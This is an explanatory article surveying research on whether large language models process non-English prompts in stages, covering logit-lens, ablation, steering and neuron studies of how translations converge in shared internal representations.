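# Staged workflow models of multilingual processing in large language models

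## Language models, layers and the tools used to look inside them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of these models handle many languages, though their training text is usually mostly English. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed that a model processes a non-English prompt in stages. In these accounts, early layers convert the prompt into an internal form that is shared across languages or close to English, middle layers work out the answer, and late layers put the answer into the user's language. Researchers disagree about how separate the stages are. To follow this disagreement, it helps to know what a layer does and how researchers can read or alter what passes through it.

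### From text to prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama 2, a family of openly available Meta models used in much of the early work, has 32,000. English words tend to need fewer tokens than words in other languages. For a short list of words, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports an average of 1.39 tokens per English word in Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and 2.12 for German.

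The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector called its embedding. In the smallest version of Llama 2, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. A stack of layers (32 in the smallest version, 80 in the largest) then revises the vector one layer at a time, without changing its length. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the running vector at that position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream.

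Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block lets a position take in information from the positions before it. If a prompt reads "The capital of France is", attention is how the last position gets hold of "France". The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of units, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe attention as mainly moving and combining information across positions, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts. For layer number ℓ the update is

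a(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + FeedForward(a(ℓ))

where h(ℓ−1) is the hidden state that enters the layer, a(ℓ) is the state between the two blocks and h(ℓ) is the state that leaves. (Attention also reads the states at earlier positions, and the formula omits a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range.)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the state after layer ℓ equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks up to that point have added. An early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. An assembly line, where one station finishes its job and hands over the product, is therefore a somewhat misleading picture of a transformer (the name of this architecture). Nothing in the design marks where one stage would end and the next begin.

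After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by an unembedding matrix U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result, z = U h, contains a score for every token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, where the probability of token t is e^z(t) divided by the sum of e^z(s) over all tokens s. The model chooses a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The hidden state at each position starts as the embedding of the token there, but by the last layer it must contain the information needed to predict the next token.

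### Why multilingual ability is a puzzle

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data. *MEXA* (2024), a paper on evaluating English-centric models, cites Llama 2 as an exception and reports that an automatic language identifier labelled 89.70% of its training text as English. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), another 8.38% is of unknown language, mainly program code, so all other languages together make up about 2%. The same paper reports a multilingual share of 8% for Llama 3, the next generation.

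The evidence for more recent models is indirect. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated the training mix of open models from the languages of random text they generated, assuming that a model's default output resembles its training data. The estimates are still weighted strongly towards English. Performance is also higher in English. In one comparison in the paper, Russian scored about ten points below English, even though Russian is the second most frequent language in CommonCrawl, a large public archive of web pages.

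Yet models do much better outside English than such shares would suggest. The standard demonstration uses MGSM, a benchmark of 250 grade-school mathematics problems professionally translated from English into ten other languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the benchmark and tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on it. Swahili made up 0.005% of PaLM's training tokens and English 78%. When the model wrote out its reasoning in the language of the question, it solved 35.2% of the Swahili problems and 62.4% of the English ones. The four rarest languages averaged 44.9%, only three percentage points below the six more common ones.

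The size of the training corpus explains part of the puzzle. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Llamas Work in English?* that 0.17% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens were German, which still comes to 3.4 billion tokens. But it is hard to believe that PaLM learned to solve word problems in Swahili from its small amount of Swahili text alone. Some of the skill must carry over from other languages, and English is the obvious candidate.

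### Translating the prompt first

Users and researchers had already found that translating a prompt into English first was a simple way to exploit a model's English. In the MGSM experiments, translating the questions with Google Translate raised PaLM's average over all eleven languages from 48.1% to 55.0%. The gain for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, was far larger, from 26.4% to 45.6%, and its score in Telugu rose from 0.4% to 42.8%. PaLM averaged 51.3% when each question was left in its own language and the model wrote only its reasoning in English.

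These gains may have come from knowledge of Telugu that GPT-3 lacked and Google Translate supplied, since Google Translate is a separate system trained on large amounts of translated text. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed this outside source by having each model translate the input into English itself, after four example translations, and then giving the translation back to the same model. Over five tasks, the average accuracy of LLaMA 30B, a predecessor of Llama 2, rose from 43.1% to 46.6%, and that of XGLM 7.5B, a model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, rose from 43.4% to 45.7%. A dedicated translation system still did better. The gains from self-translation are modest, but they cannot come from new knowledge, since the same model does both steps.

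The success of explicit translation suggested that a model might also go through English internally, without writing any English down. Wendler and colleagues give this success as a motive for their study, and they note that many people already assumed that models did this. But the success is also evidence against a perfect internal detour, because translating the prompt beforehand would gain nothing if the model already converted it perfectly into English in its early layers. The results of Etxaniz and colleagues fit a model that carries much of its ability across languages but loses some of it in the process.

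Translating first remains common, but its value now depends more on the language and the task. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) found that answering directly can beat translation in languages the model handles well, while translation still helps in languages with little training data. *Beyond English* (2025) got the best results from translating only some parts of a prompt. *No One Fits All* (2026) trained a small classifier to choose between translating and answering directly for each language and task. For low-resource languages, the classifier tended to choose translation even where the translation was imperfect.

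### An earlier precedent

The idea that different layers process different aspects of language predates current chat models. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It is an encoder, which means it produces representations of a text rather than writing replies. A separate component uses these representations to predict labels such as parts of speech. Several studies of such models found that early layers were language-specific and later ones more language-neutral.

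In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) reset two neighbouring layers of mBERT at a time to random values, trained the model to parse English sentences, and then tested it on English and other languages. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the English score by less than one point, but lowered scores in the other languages by an average of 15.77 points. Resetting the top two layers barely lowered the English score and raised scores in the other languages by a point. Transferring the parsing skill to other languages therefore depended on the lower layers more than the upper ones.

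However, when Muller and colleagues compared hidden states for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, the similarity rose up to layer 5 and then declined. An encoder that outputs grammatical labels never has to produce Russian or Arabic text, so mBERT offers no precedent for a final stage that puts the answer back into words.

### Reading a hidden state as words

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, and nothing about it looks English or Chinese. The logit lens, a method from 2020, gets around this by exploiting the fact that the vector has the same length after every layer. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the final output step to it early:

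p(ℓ) = softmax(U h(ℓ))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is roughly what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers. In practice, one also applies the final rescaling step. The method requires no training, and repeating it at each layer shows how a prediction forms.

Wendler and colleagues give what has become the standard example. Their prompt lists the French words for "virtue", "seat", "snow" and "mountain", each on its own line with its Chinese translation. A fifth line gives the French "fleur", then the label for Chinese, and ends after an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token is 花 ("flower"). The lens, applied to Llama 2's hidden state at that quotation mark, produces nothing sensible in the early layers. In the middle layers the top token is the English word "flower", which appears nowhere in the prompt. 花 becomes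 the top token only in the last layers.

Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is a word in English, French and German), and a word that splits into several tokens is hard to track. For the Chinese tests, Wendler and colleagues therefore used words that are a single token in Chinese and have a single-token English translation, so that they could read the probability of each version directly from the lens.

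This result may not mean that the model translated "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. The lens can only output vocabulary tokens, so it will produce some word whether or not the model is using one. Barez and colleagues add that a middle layer may arrange its information quite differently from the format the output step needs. A variant, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer to address this mismatch. Barez and colleagues also point out that the lens is correlational, meaning that it shows what can be recovered from a state, which is not necessarily what later layers use. The lens has a further limit that matters for staged accounts in particular, because the final position is predicting the next token and so reveals more about the answer taking shape than about how the model took in the question.

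### Changing the model to see what breaks

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these tools for non-experts, distinguishes observational techniques, which read the model's internal state without changing it, from interventional ones, which change that state and measure the effect on the output. The logit lens is observational. A claim that some layers perform a certain job eventually needs to be tested with an intervention.

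The word **neuron** usually means one unit in the wide middle part of a feed-forward block. One set of weights determines when the unit becomes active, and another determines what it then adds to the residual stream. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for any single row or column of a parameter matrix, including those in attention. Neuron counts from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

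**Ablation.** Ablating part of a model means switching it off, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. If the model's French gets worse and its English does not, the part matters for French. However, ablation can itself create artefacts by putting the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

In **activation patching**, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, they could take a state from the "fleur" prompt, insert it into a run on the same prompt with "neige" (snow) replacing "fleur", and check whether the output changes from 雪 to 花. If it does, the copied state carried enough information to determine the answer.

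A **steering vector** is a direction v that one adds to a hidden state h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes the common way to compute v, which is to average the hidden states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. For example, subtracting the average for English prompts from the average for Thai prompts would give a vector that points from English towards Thai.

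A **sparse autoencoder** is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of candidate features, under a penalty that keeps only a few active at a time. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each feature will instead represent one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a language, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an imperfect reconstruction may not behave like the original state.

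**Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Unlike steering, it permanently changes the model's weights. It can update all the weights, or only those in chosen layers or neurons while the rest stay frozen.

All of these tools need a task on which to measure the effect. MGSM is the usual test of mathematics, though it is now almost too easy for recent models. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) listed several with scores close to 90%. For reading, there are XQuAD, which has questions about the same short passages in about a dozen languages, and Belebele, a multiple-choice test in 122 language variants. Zhao and colleagues use XQuAD to measure understanding and MGSM to measure reasoning. But a model cannot solve a word problem in Chinese without understanding the Chinese, so a researcher cannot tell from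 a drop on MGSM alone which of the two abilities was damaged.

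## What the staged accounts claim and what would make the stages separate

A drop in a benchmark score is evidence for or against a staged account only if the account specifies which layers do what. Most current versions derive from two 2024 accounts, MWork by Zhao and colleagues and a three-space picture by Wendler and colleagues. The two accounts differ on what the early layers do, what kind of representation the middle layers use and where the boundaries between stages are, though later papers often treat them as one idea.

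### MWork

In the MWork ("multilingual workflow") account, a model's layers form three consecutive groups. The understanding layers convert a non-English query into English, the task-solving layers work out the answer in English, and the generation layers put the answer into the language of the query. Within the task-solving layers, attention does the reasoning in English, while the feed-forward blocks supply multilingual knowledge. If a user asks in Chinese how many legs three spiders have, the early layers would turn the question into English, feed-forward blocks would supply the fact that a spider has eight legs, attention would handle the multiplication, and the last layers would produce the answer in Chinese.

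Zhao and colleagues mostly write that the model converts the query into English, but in one passage they say the early layers produce "a unified representation", which need not be English.

Zhao and colleagues also set the boundaries between the blocks by experiment rather than from theory. They tried several and kept those where switching off language-specific neurons hurt Chinese reading most relative to English. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, this gave eight understanding layers and two generation layers out of 32. In Mistral 7B, another open model of the same depth, it gave six and three.

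### Input space, concept space and output space

Wendler and colleagues describe the path of a single hidden state, the one at the end of the prompt. For the largest Llama 2, they divide the path as follows:

- **Input space (layers 1–40).** The model builds a better representation of the current token. It joins the pieces of split words and combines words into larger units. It is not yet working on the next token.
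- **Concept space (layers 41–70).** The hidden state now represents the idea that the next word should express. It lies near the output vectors of all the tokens that could express this idea, in any language, but nearest to the English ones. Wendler and colleagues attribute this to the model's overwhelming exposure to English. The state also carries other information, including which language the answer should be in.
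- **Output space (layers 71–80).** The model maps the concept to a word in the target language and discards information that it does not need for predicting that word.

They reject the idea that the model first translates into English and then "restarts" from there. In their view, the lens shows "flower" on the way to 花 because the concept of a flower lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They would call English a pivot, but in a semantic rather than a purely lexical sense.

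Later papers have partly swapped the two accounts. *LinguaMap* (2026) credits Wendler and colleagues with a "multilingual workflow hypothesis", and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites them for the claim that Llama models translate French into English before translating it into Chinese. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) restates the account of Zhao and colleagues but replaces English with an intermediate shared space. In the version now in common use, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) summarises it, early layers map the input into a shared space that leans towards English in English-centric models.

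### Three readings of the middle stage

The middle stage can therefore be read in at least three ways. On the **English-word reading**, which is MWork taken literally, the middle layers represent English words and the answer depends on those words. On the **biased-space reading**, the middle layers use a space shared by all languages but closer to English. Wendler and colleagues hold this view, and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) extends a similar view to images and sound. On the **neutral-space reading**, the shared space is no closer to one language than to another, and any English that a probe finds there comes from the probe.

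The difference matters where English lacks a distinction that other languages make. French has two words for "you", *tu* and *vous*, and German has a similar pair. A model that translated from French to German through English words would lose this distinction unless it carried the information separately, while a shared space could keep it.

Few people think that English is special in itself, so under the English-word reading, a model trained mainly on Chinese should process even a French prompt through Chinese words. Under the biased-space reading, Chinese words should lie nearest to the model's intermediate states. Finding Chinese words with the logit lens would therefore fit both readings. It would also be compatible with a neutral space, since the lens uses an output step that the model learned mostly from Chinese text.

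Models trained on a balanced mix of languages provide a more informative test. On the English-word reading, balanced training would favor no single language, so the model would have to use an arbitrary one or several. On the biased-space reading, the shared space should remain, but its bias should shrink or vary with the prompt. On the neutral-space reading, the training mix should not affect the middle stage, provided the model has seen enough of each language.

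Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, applied the logit lens to three models of 13 billion parameters. On Japanese tasks, Llama 2's intermediate layers showed English. Those of Swallow, which is Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, showed both English and Japanese. LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese, showed almost no English when the prompt and the answer were both Japanese. Its middle layers favoured Japanese when it had to produce Chinese, and English when it had to produce French. These results are hard to reconcile with a single internal language and fit better with a shared space whose bias depends on the target language, although the test set had only 166 items.

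Results from other models also suggest that the middle layers need not use English. Zhao and colleagues found that the middle layers of Chinese Llama, a Llama model with extra training on Chinese, contained mostly Chinese whatever the language of the query. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports English-like middle states in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but none in mGPT, an older multilingual model.

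Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of the training mix more directly by training their own small models. The text covered five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of it. One further model saw only French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal parts. They then broke the models' computation into features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder and gave each feature f a score,

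H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

where p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. The score is zero for a feature that responds to one language and highest for one that responds equally to all. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, and this held even without English. In a 4-layer model the pattern was absent.

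So a shared middle stage does not require English or any other dominant language. But this result cannot show whether the shared space is biased or neutral, because a feature can be active in all five languages and still push the hidden state towards English words. Relying on a single probe is also risky, because *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two ways of identifying the internal language throughout training and found that they seldom agreed.

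### Four tests of separability

Whether the middle stage is language-neutral or English-like doesn't determine how separate the stages are. Either kind of middle stage could start and stop abruptly or fade in and out over twenty layers. Separability can mean at least four things, and a model's stages might be separable in some of these senses but not others.

**Fixed order** means that every prompt goes through the stages in the same sequence during one pass through the layers. The definition is limited to one pass because the model starts again at the first layer for every token it writes. The order would count as fixed if researchers tried prompts in ten languages and could always recover the meaning of the question at an earlier layer than the answer, and the answer at an earlier layer than its final wording. If the model selected the Thai wording for Thai prompts before it had computed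 the answer, the last two stages would be reversed and the order would not be fixed.

**Stable boundaries** means that a stage starts and ends at about the same depth across tasks, languages and models. A pass would be a boundary at layer 8 of 32 for Chinese reading questions that turned up again, within a layer or two, for Swahili mathematics, and at a quarter of the depth in other models. If the Swahili problems moved it to layer 15, the test would fail. The boundaries that researchers have used so far are far apart:

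| Source | Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Vicuna 7B (32 layers) | 1–8 | 9–30 | 31–32 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | 1–6 | 7–29 | 30–32 |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 70B (80 layers) | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–80 |
| *Copy First, Translate Later* | A 24-layer model | 1–10 | 11–16 | 17–24 |

The early stage takes up between a fifth and a half of the model, and the late stage between a sixteenth and a third. Some of this variation must come from the methods. Zhao and colleagues looked for damage to Chinese, while Wendler and colleagues looked at what could be read with the lens. A layer can matter for understanding Chinese well before or after the next word becomes readable, so the table does not show that the models differ this much.

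**Selective damage** means that harming one stage spares the functions of the others. Suppose that after part of its early layers was disabled, a model could no longer answer questions about a Chinese passage but could still answer them about the English version and write fluent Chinese when instructed in English. Suppose also that damage to the late layers spoiled its written Chinese but not its understanding of Chinese. Together, these results would pass the test. Both are needed because one task may simply be more fragile than the other. If the early damage also ruined the model's written Chinese, the test would fail.

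The damage caused by removing a layer is also hard to interpret. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven major open models, neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream. Removing one layer may therefore leave the next one counteracting a contribution that is no longer there.

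**Exchangeable parts** means that a stage from one model can serve the same function in another. One test would use two versions of the same base model, one fine-tuned on Bengali and the other on English mathematics, and combine the outer layers of the first with the middle layers of the second. The test would succeed if the combined model solved mathematics problems in Bengali better than either version, and fail if it produced nonsense. A success would be unconvincing if exchanging a random set of layers worked just as well. Because both versions started from the same weights, even a clear success would be little evidence that unrelated models could exchange parts.

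### Stages in English-only processing

Even stages that passed all four tests might have little to do with multilingual processing. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found evidence of stages using the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Removing a middle layer did little harm, but removing the first was catastrophic in every model. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages:

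1. **Detokenization.** Attention looks mostly at nearby tokens and joins the pieces of words and names.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up features such as which sense of "bank" the text intends. These become easiest to read near the middle, but the logit lens still shows no confident prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons that each favour certain tokens jointly narrow down the next word.
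4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens become more common and remove unlikely candidates.

The version published in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration" and presents the scheme as a hypothesis. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may perform several stages at once, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

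This account closely resembles the three spaces described by Wendler and colleagues. In both, the first half of the model assembles words and meanings without a readable prediction, a prediction then forms, and the last layers refine it. So that sequence alone is not evidence of a multilingual workflow.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, take the general stages as their starting point and propose that translation mostly reuses them: the model reads the source sentence into abstract features and writes the target sentence from those features. If so, it should be possible to predict the quality of a translation from the model's ability in each language separately. They fitted

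t(S,T) = β(S) l(S) + β(T) l(T) + β(0)

where t is the translation score from language S to language T, l is the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in one language, and the βs are fitted constants. For Llama 3.1 8B, this explained 73.9% of the variation across language pairs. Adding a term for the interaction between the two languages raised the figure only to 74.1%.

Brinton and colleagues also looked for the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) that mattered most for translating correctly. In Llama, these heads clustered in layers 13 and 14 of 32, and several were among the most important for all 56 translation directions tested. Disabling the top ten also hurt question answering within a single language, though it had less effect on a test of grammar. So much of what the middle layers do in translation seems to be ordinary language processing, though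 Brinton and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to translation.

To add to the general stages, a multilingual account must show more than that damage to the early layers hurts Chinese more than English, because non-English words often split into more tokens and so depend more on detokenization. Harrasse and colleagues saw this with Arabic, where the first layers were reassembling words even though the tokenizer had been built from equal amounts of all five languages. A fair comparison would use English words that split into as many tokens as the Chinese words.

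To support the claim about the middle layers, researchers must show that the model uses the same internal states to solve a problem in different languages, and that these states affect the answer. Finding a middle stage in each language separately is not enough. In the late layers, the switch from "flower" to 花 could be a choice between two words for the same thing, like the choice between "big" and "large" that a model writing only English also has to make. To establish a separate output-language stage, researchers would need to find something in the late layers that changes the language of many different words without changing their meanings.

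## How early layers bring different languages into a shared space

The first layers often start from fragments that are not words in any language. In an example from *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Llama 3 splits the Chinese sentence 今天是开心的一天 ("Today is a happy day") into six tokens. 今天 ("today") gets its own token, but 开心 ("happy") splits into 开 ("open") and 心 ("heart"), and the particle 的 shares a token with half of the next word. The embedding table therefore supplies vectors for "open" and "heart" but not for "happy". To bring this sentence close to its English translation, the model has to rebuild the words and give them a representation that does not depend on Chinese.

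### Rebuilding words from fragments

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested the rebuilding step with English words that normally form a single token. The researchers split each word artificially and applied the logit lens to the last fragment at every layer. The lens recovered the whole word from that fragment, most often around layer 15.

Rebuilding words from fragments seems to start much earlier. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) compared splits that Llama 2 7B repairs well, such as "po" + "or", with splits it repairs badly, such as "err" + "or". They copied the output of the second layer's attention block from a good case into a bad one. On average, this change closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction, and it made the model rebuild the word from the good case. Attention passes along a weak signal about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward block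 combines it with the current fragment. The process takes one to five layers in models that encode word positions as Llama does. Across all twelve models tested, it fell within the first 6–30% of the model's depth.

A model can also fail to reassemble a word that has been split into pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 continued with words like "technology", as it does for the intact word. But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

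For these artificial splits, both teams needed English words that the tokenizer also has as a single token, so they could compare the split and intact versions. Many Tamil or Amharic words have no single-token version, so these results can't show how many layers the same process takes in those languages.

### Measuring convergence

To find out whether translations end up close together, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity of their hidden states,

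cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This requires one vector per sentence, although a sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens. Some studies take the state at the last token, which has access to everything before it. *LinguaMap* averages over all tokens instead, because matching tokens one by one across languages adds noise.

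A high cosine means little by itself, because hidden states of unrelated sentences can also point in similar directions. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline at each layer:

G(ℓ) = average cosine of translation pairs − average cosine of non-matching pairs

If translations scored 0.90 and random pairs 0.88, G would be 0.02, and most of the apparent convergence would be unrelated to meaning.

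The baseline matters most for languages with little training data. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) measured the similarity of random pairs of tokens within each of 30 languages, using nine models. In most layers, the less training text a language had, the more its vectors crowded together. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the amount of text and similarity was −0.95. The raw cosine similarity between a Wolof sentence and an English one may therefore reflect crowding as much as shared meaning.

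Other measures compare neighbourhoods. They find the nearest English sentences to each English sentence, do the same among the Japanese translations, and count how many neighbours match. However, two languages can have matching neighbourhoods in completely different regions of the space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found similar geometry even in models trained separately on one language each, and a single rotation was enough to map one model's hidden states onto another's.

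Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, call matching neighbourhoods "similarity" and reserve "alignment" for cases where two languages encode the same information along the same directions. Staged accounts require at least some alignment, because the middle layers apply the same weights to every language. The cosine gain G tests for alignment more directly than neighbour counts do. Another test is to train a simple classifier, or probe, on English hidden states and apply it unchanged to those of another language.

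### The semantic hub study

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* measured G on 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mix. The researchers ended each sentence with the words "This represents" or the Chinese equivalent, because the models tended to switch to their main language after a full stop. Translations were more similar than non-matching pairs in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. The BLOOM result agrees with what Harrasse and colleagues found in their small models.

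The same comparison worked for inputs other than ordinary language:

- **Arithmetic.** "5+3" was closer to "five plus three" than to other expressions. It was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers, than to expressions with a different value.
- **Sentence structure.** Sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" were closer to a formal description of who did what than to the same description with the two names swapped. Because the swap leaves the vocabulary unchanged, shared words cannot explain the result. BLOOM did little better than chance on this test.
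- **Images and sound.** In models trained on pictures or audio as well as text, inputs were closer to their own captions or labels than to random ones.

To test whether the models use this shared space, the researchers also steered them. They subtracted Llama 3's hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good", both at layer 17, and added the difference to the model's states while it continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. The English pair shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the equivalent words in the language of the text, usually with little loss of fluency. English worked better in one case, when Llama 2 was steered to make Spanish text more negative. The English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish words lowered it only to 0.143.

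In the arithmetic intervention, the model was given "4=1+", which it would normally complete with "3". The researchers added the direction from "three" to "two", taken from English number words, and counted a success only if the model wrote "2+1", so that the sum was still correct. At the best strength, it did so in more than 90% of cases. English directions also made Llama 2 add a start value to up to 67% of the Python `range` calls tested. In an image model, they changed the reported colour in over 80% of cases at the best layer. They also shifted an audio model's answers about whether an animal it heard was a mammal.

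These interventions show that some directions derived from English have the intended effect on other kinds of input, which would be hard to explain if each language had its own separate region. They do not show that the model needs English, because a "good minus bad" direction from English should work on Spanish text under the English-word, biased-space and neutral-space readings alike. A test that could separate these readings would steer Chinese text with Spanish words and check whether they worked less well than English ones. The study compared English only with the language of the text itself, used one pair of words per language, and ran the sentiment test only on the two Llama models. Its evidence for English in particular comes from the logit lens, where the words closest to the middle states were in each model's dominant language, with no clear language in BLOOM.

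### Neurons that move states in and out

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for feed-forward neurons that make the hidden states of different languages converge. They studied Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three 32-layer models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, which was designed to be multilingual.

For each layer, they averaged the hidden states of 1,000 sentences to find the centre of a language's region. They took the centre of the shared space to be the average over English sentences and their translations into that language. They then scored each neuron i by how much its contribution alone moves a state towards a target centre C:

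score(i) = average over sentences of [cos(a + αᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(a, C)]

Here a is the state just before the feed-forward block, αᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is the vector it adds. **Type-1 neurons** are those with the highest scores in layers 1–20 when C is the shared centre. **Type-2 neurons** are those with the highest scores in layers 21–32 when C is the centre of the language in question. Tezuka and Inoue chose the split at layer 20 beforehand, so the split is not evidence of a boundary there. Within these ranges, Type-1 neurons were common in the first layers and again in the middle, and most Type-2 neurons were in the final layer.

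Setting the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons to zero, about 0.2% of all neurons, sharply reduced the gap between translations and non-matching pairs. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. To see what this does to answers, Tezuka and Inoue used MKQA, a set of factual questions, and scored the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For questions on which Llama 3 8B originally scored above 0.5, the averages were:

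| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Random neurons off | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Type-1 neurons off | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Llama 3 8B's scores on MMLU-ProX, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 20% in Japanese, 21% in Korean and 27% in French to exactly zero in all three. Mistral's score fell from 17.5% to 7.2% in Japanese, and Aya Expanse's scores fell by eight to ten points in each language.

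Tezuka and Inoue conclude that Type-1 neurons are essential for reasoning because they bring the input into the shared space. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. A multiple-choice score of zero is worse than guessing, and Llama 3 produced gibberish in a separate writing test with these neurons off, so it had probably lost the ability to write an answer at all. Aya Expanse provides better evidence because its text stayed mostly coherent while its scores fell. The pattern across languages also fits the hypothesis poorly. Dutch and Italian are already close to English in the first layers and should need the least transfer, yet they lost the most on MKQA. The ablation tests also did not include English questions, where a large drop would suggest that these neurons serve a general function that every language depends on.

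Switching off Type-2 neurons, by contrast, sometimes changed only the language of the answer. When asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline, Llama 3 wrote a suitable one in English. Aya Expanse replied in Chinese to a Japanese question about climate change. Many of Llama 3's other outputs were gibberish, but these cases fit the idea that Type-2 neurons move an answer towards a particular language.

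Most Type-1 neurons were not specific to any language. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how much of the variation in its activation depends on whether the sentence is in the target language, and treated scores above 0.1 as a correlation. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons averaged 0.03 for Dutch and Italian and 0.05 for Korean. Only the Japanese average, 0.16, was above the threshold. Type-2 neurons averaged between 0.16 and 0.25.

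The languages also shared many Type-1 neurons. Of all the neurons on the Dutch or the Italian list, 75% were on both, and even for Dutch and Japanese the figure was 39%. Switching off the Dutch Type-1 neurons disturbed Llama's hidden states for Japanese about as much as switching off the Japanese ones. With Type-2 neurons, switching off the Dutch set disturbed Japanese far less than switching off the Japanese set.

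Some of this overlap comes from the method, because English sentences make up half of every shared centre. The result still matters for MWork because Zhao and colleagues located their understanding layers by switching off language-specific neurons, a search that would miss most of the neurons that seem to bring languages together.

### Where alignment is weak

Even at their closest, Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with English in any of the three models. Likely reasons are differences in script, language family and amount of training data, but their effects are hard to separate because these differences tend to occur together.

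In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of …" and replaced only the name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. A consistent model should rank the possible answers the same way for both versions. Consistency was lower for languages that were from outside Europe, outside the Indo-European family or not written in the Latin script. Script mattered most in both Llama 3 and XLM-R, an older encoder, and less in models with a separate encoder and decoder.

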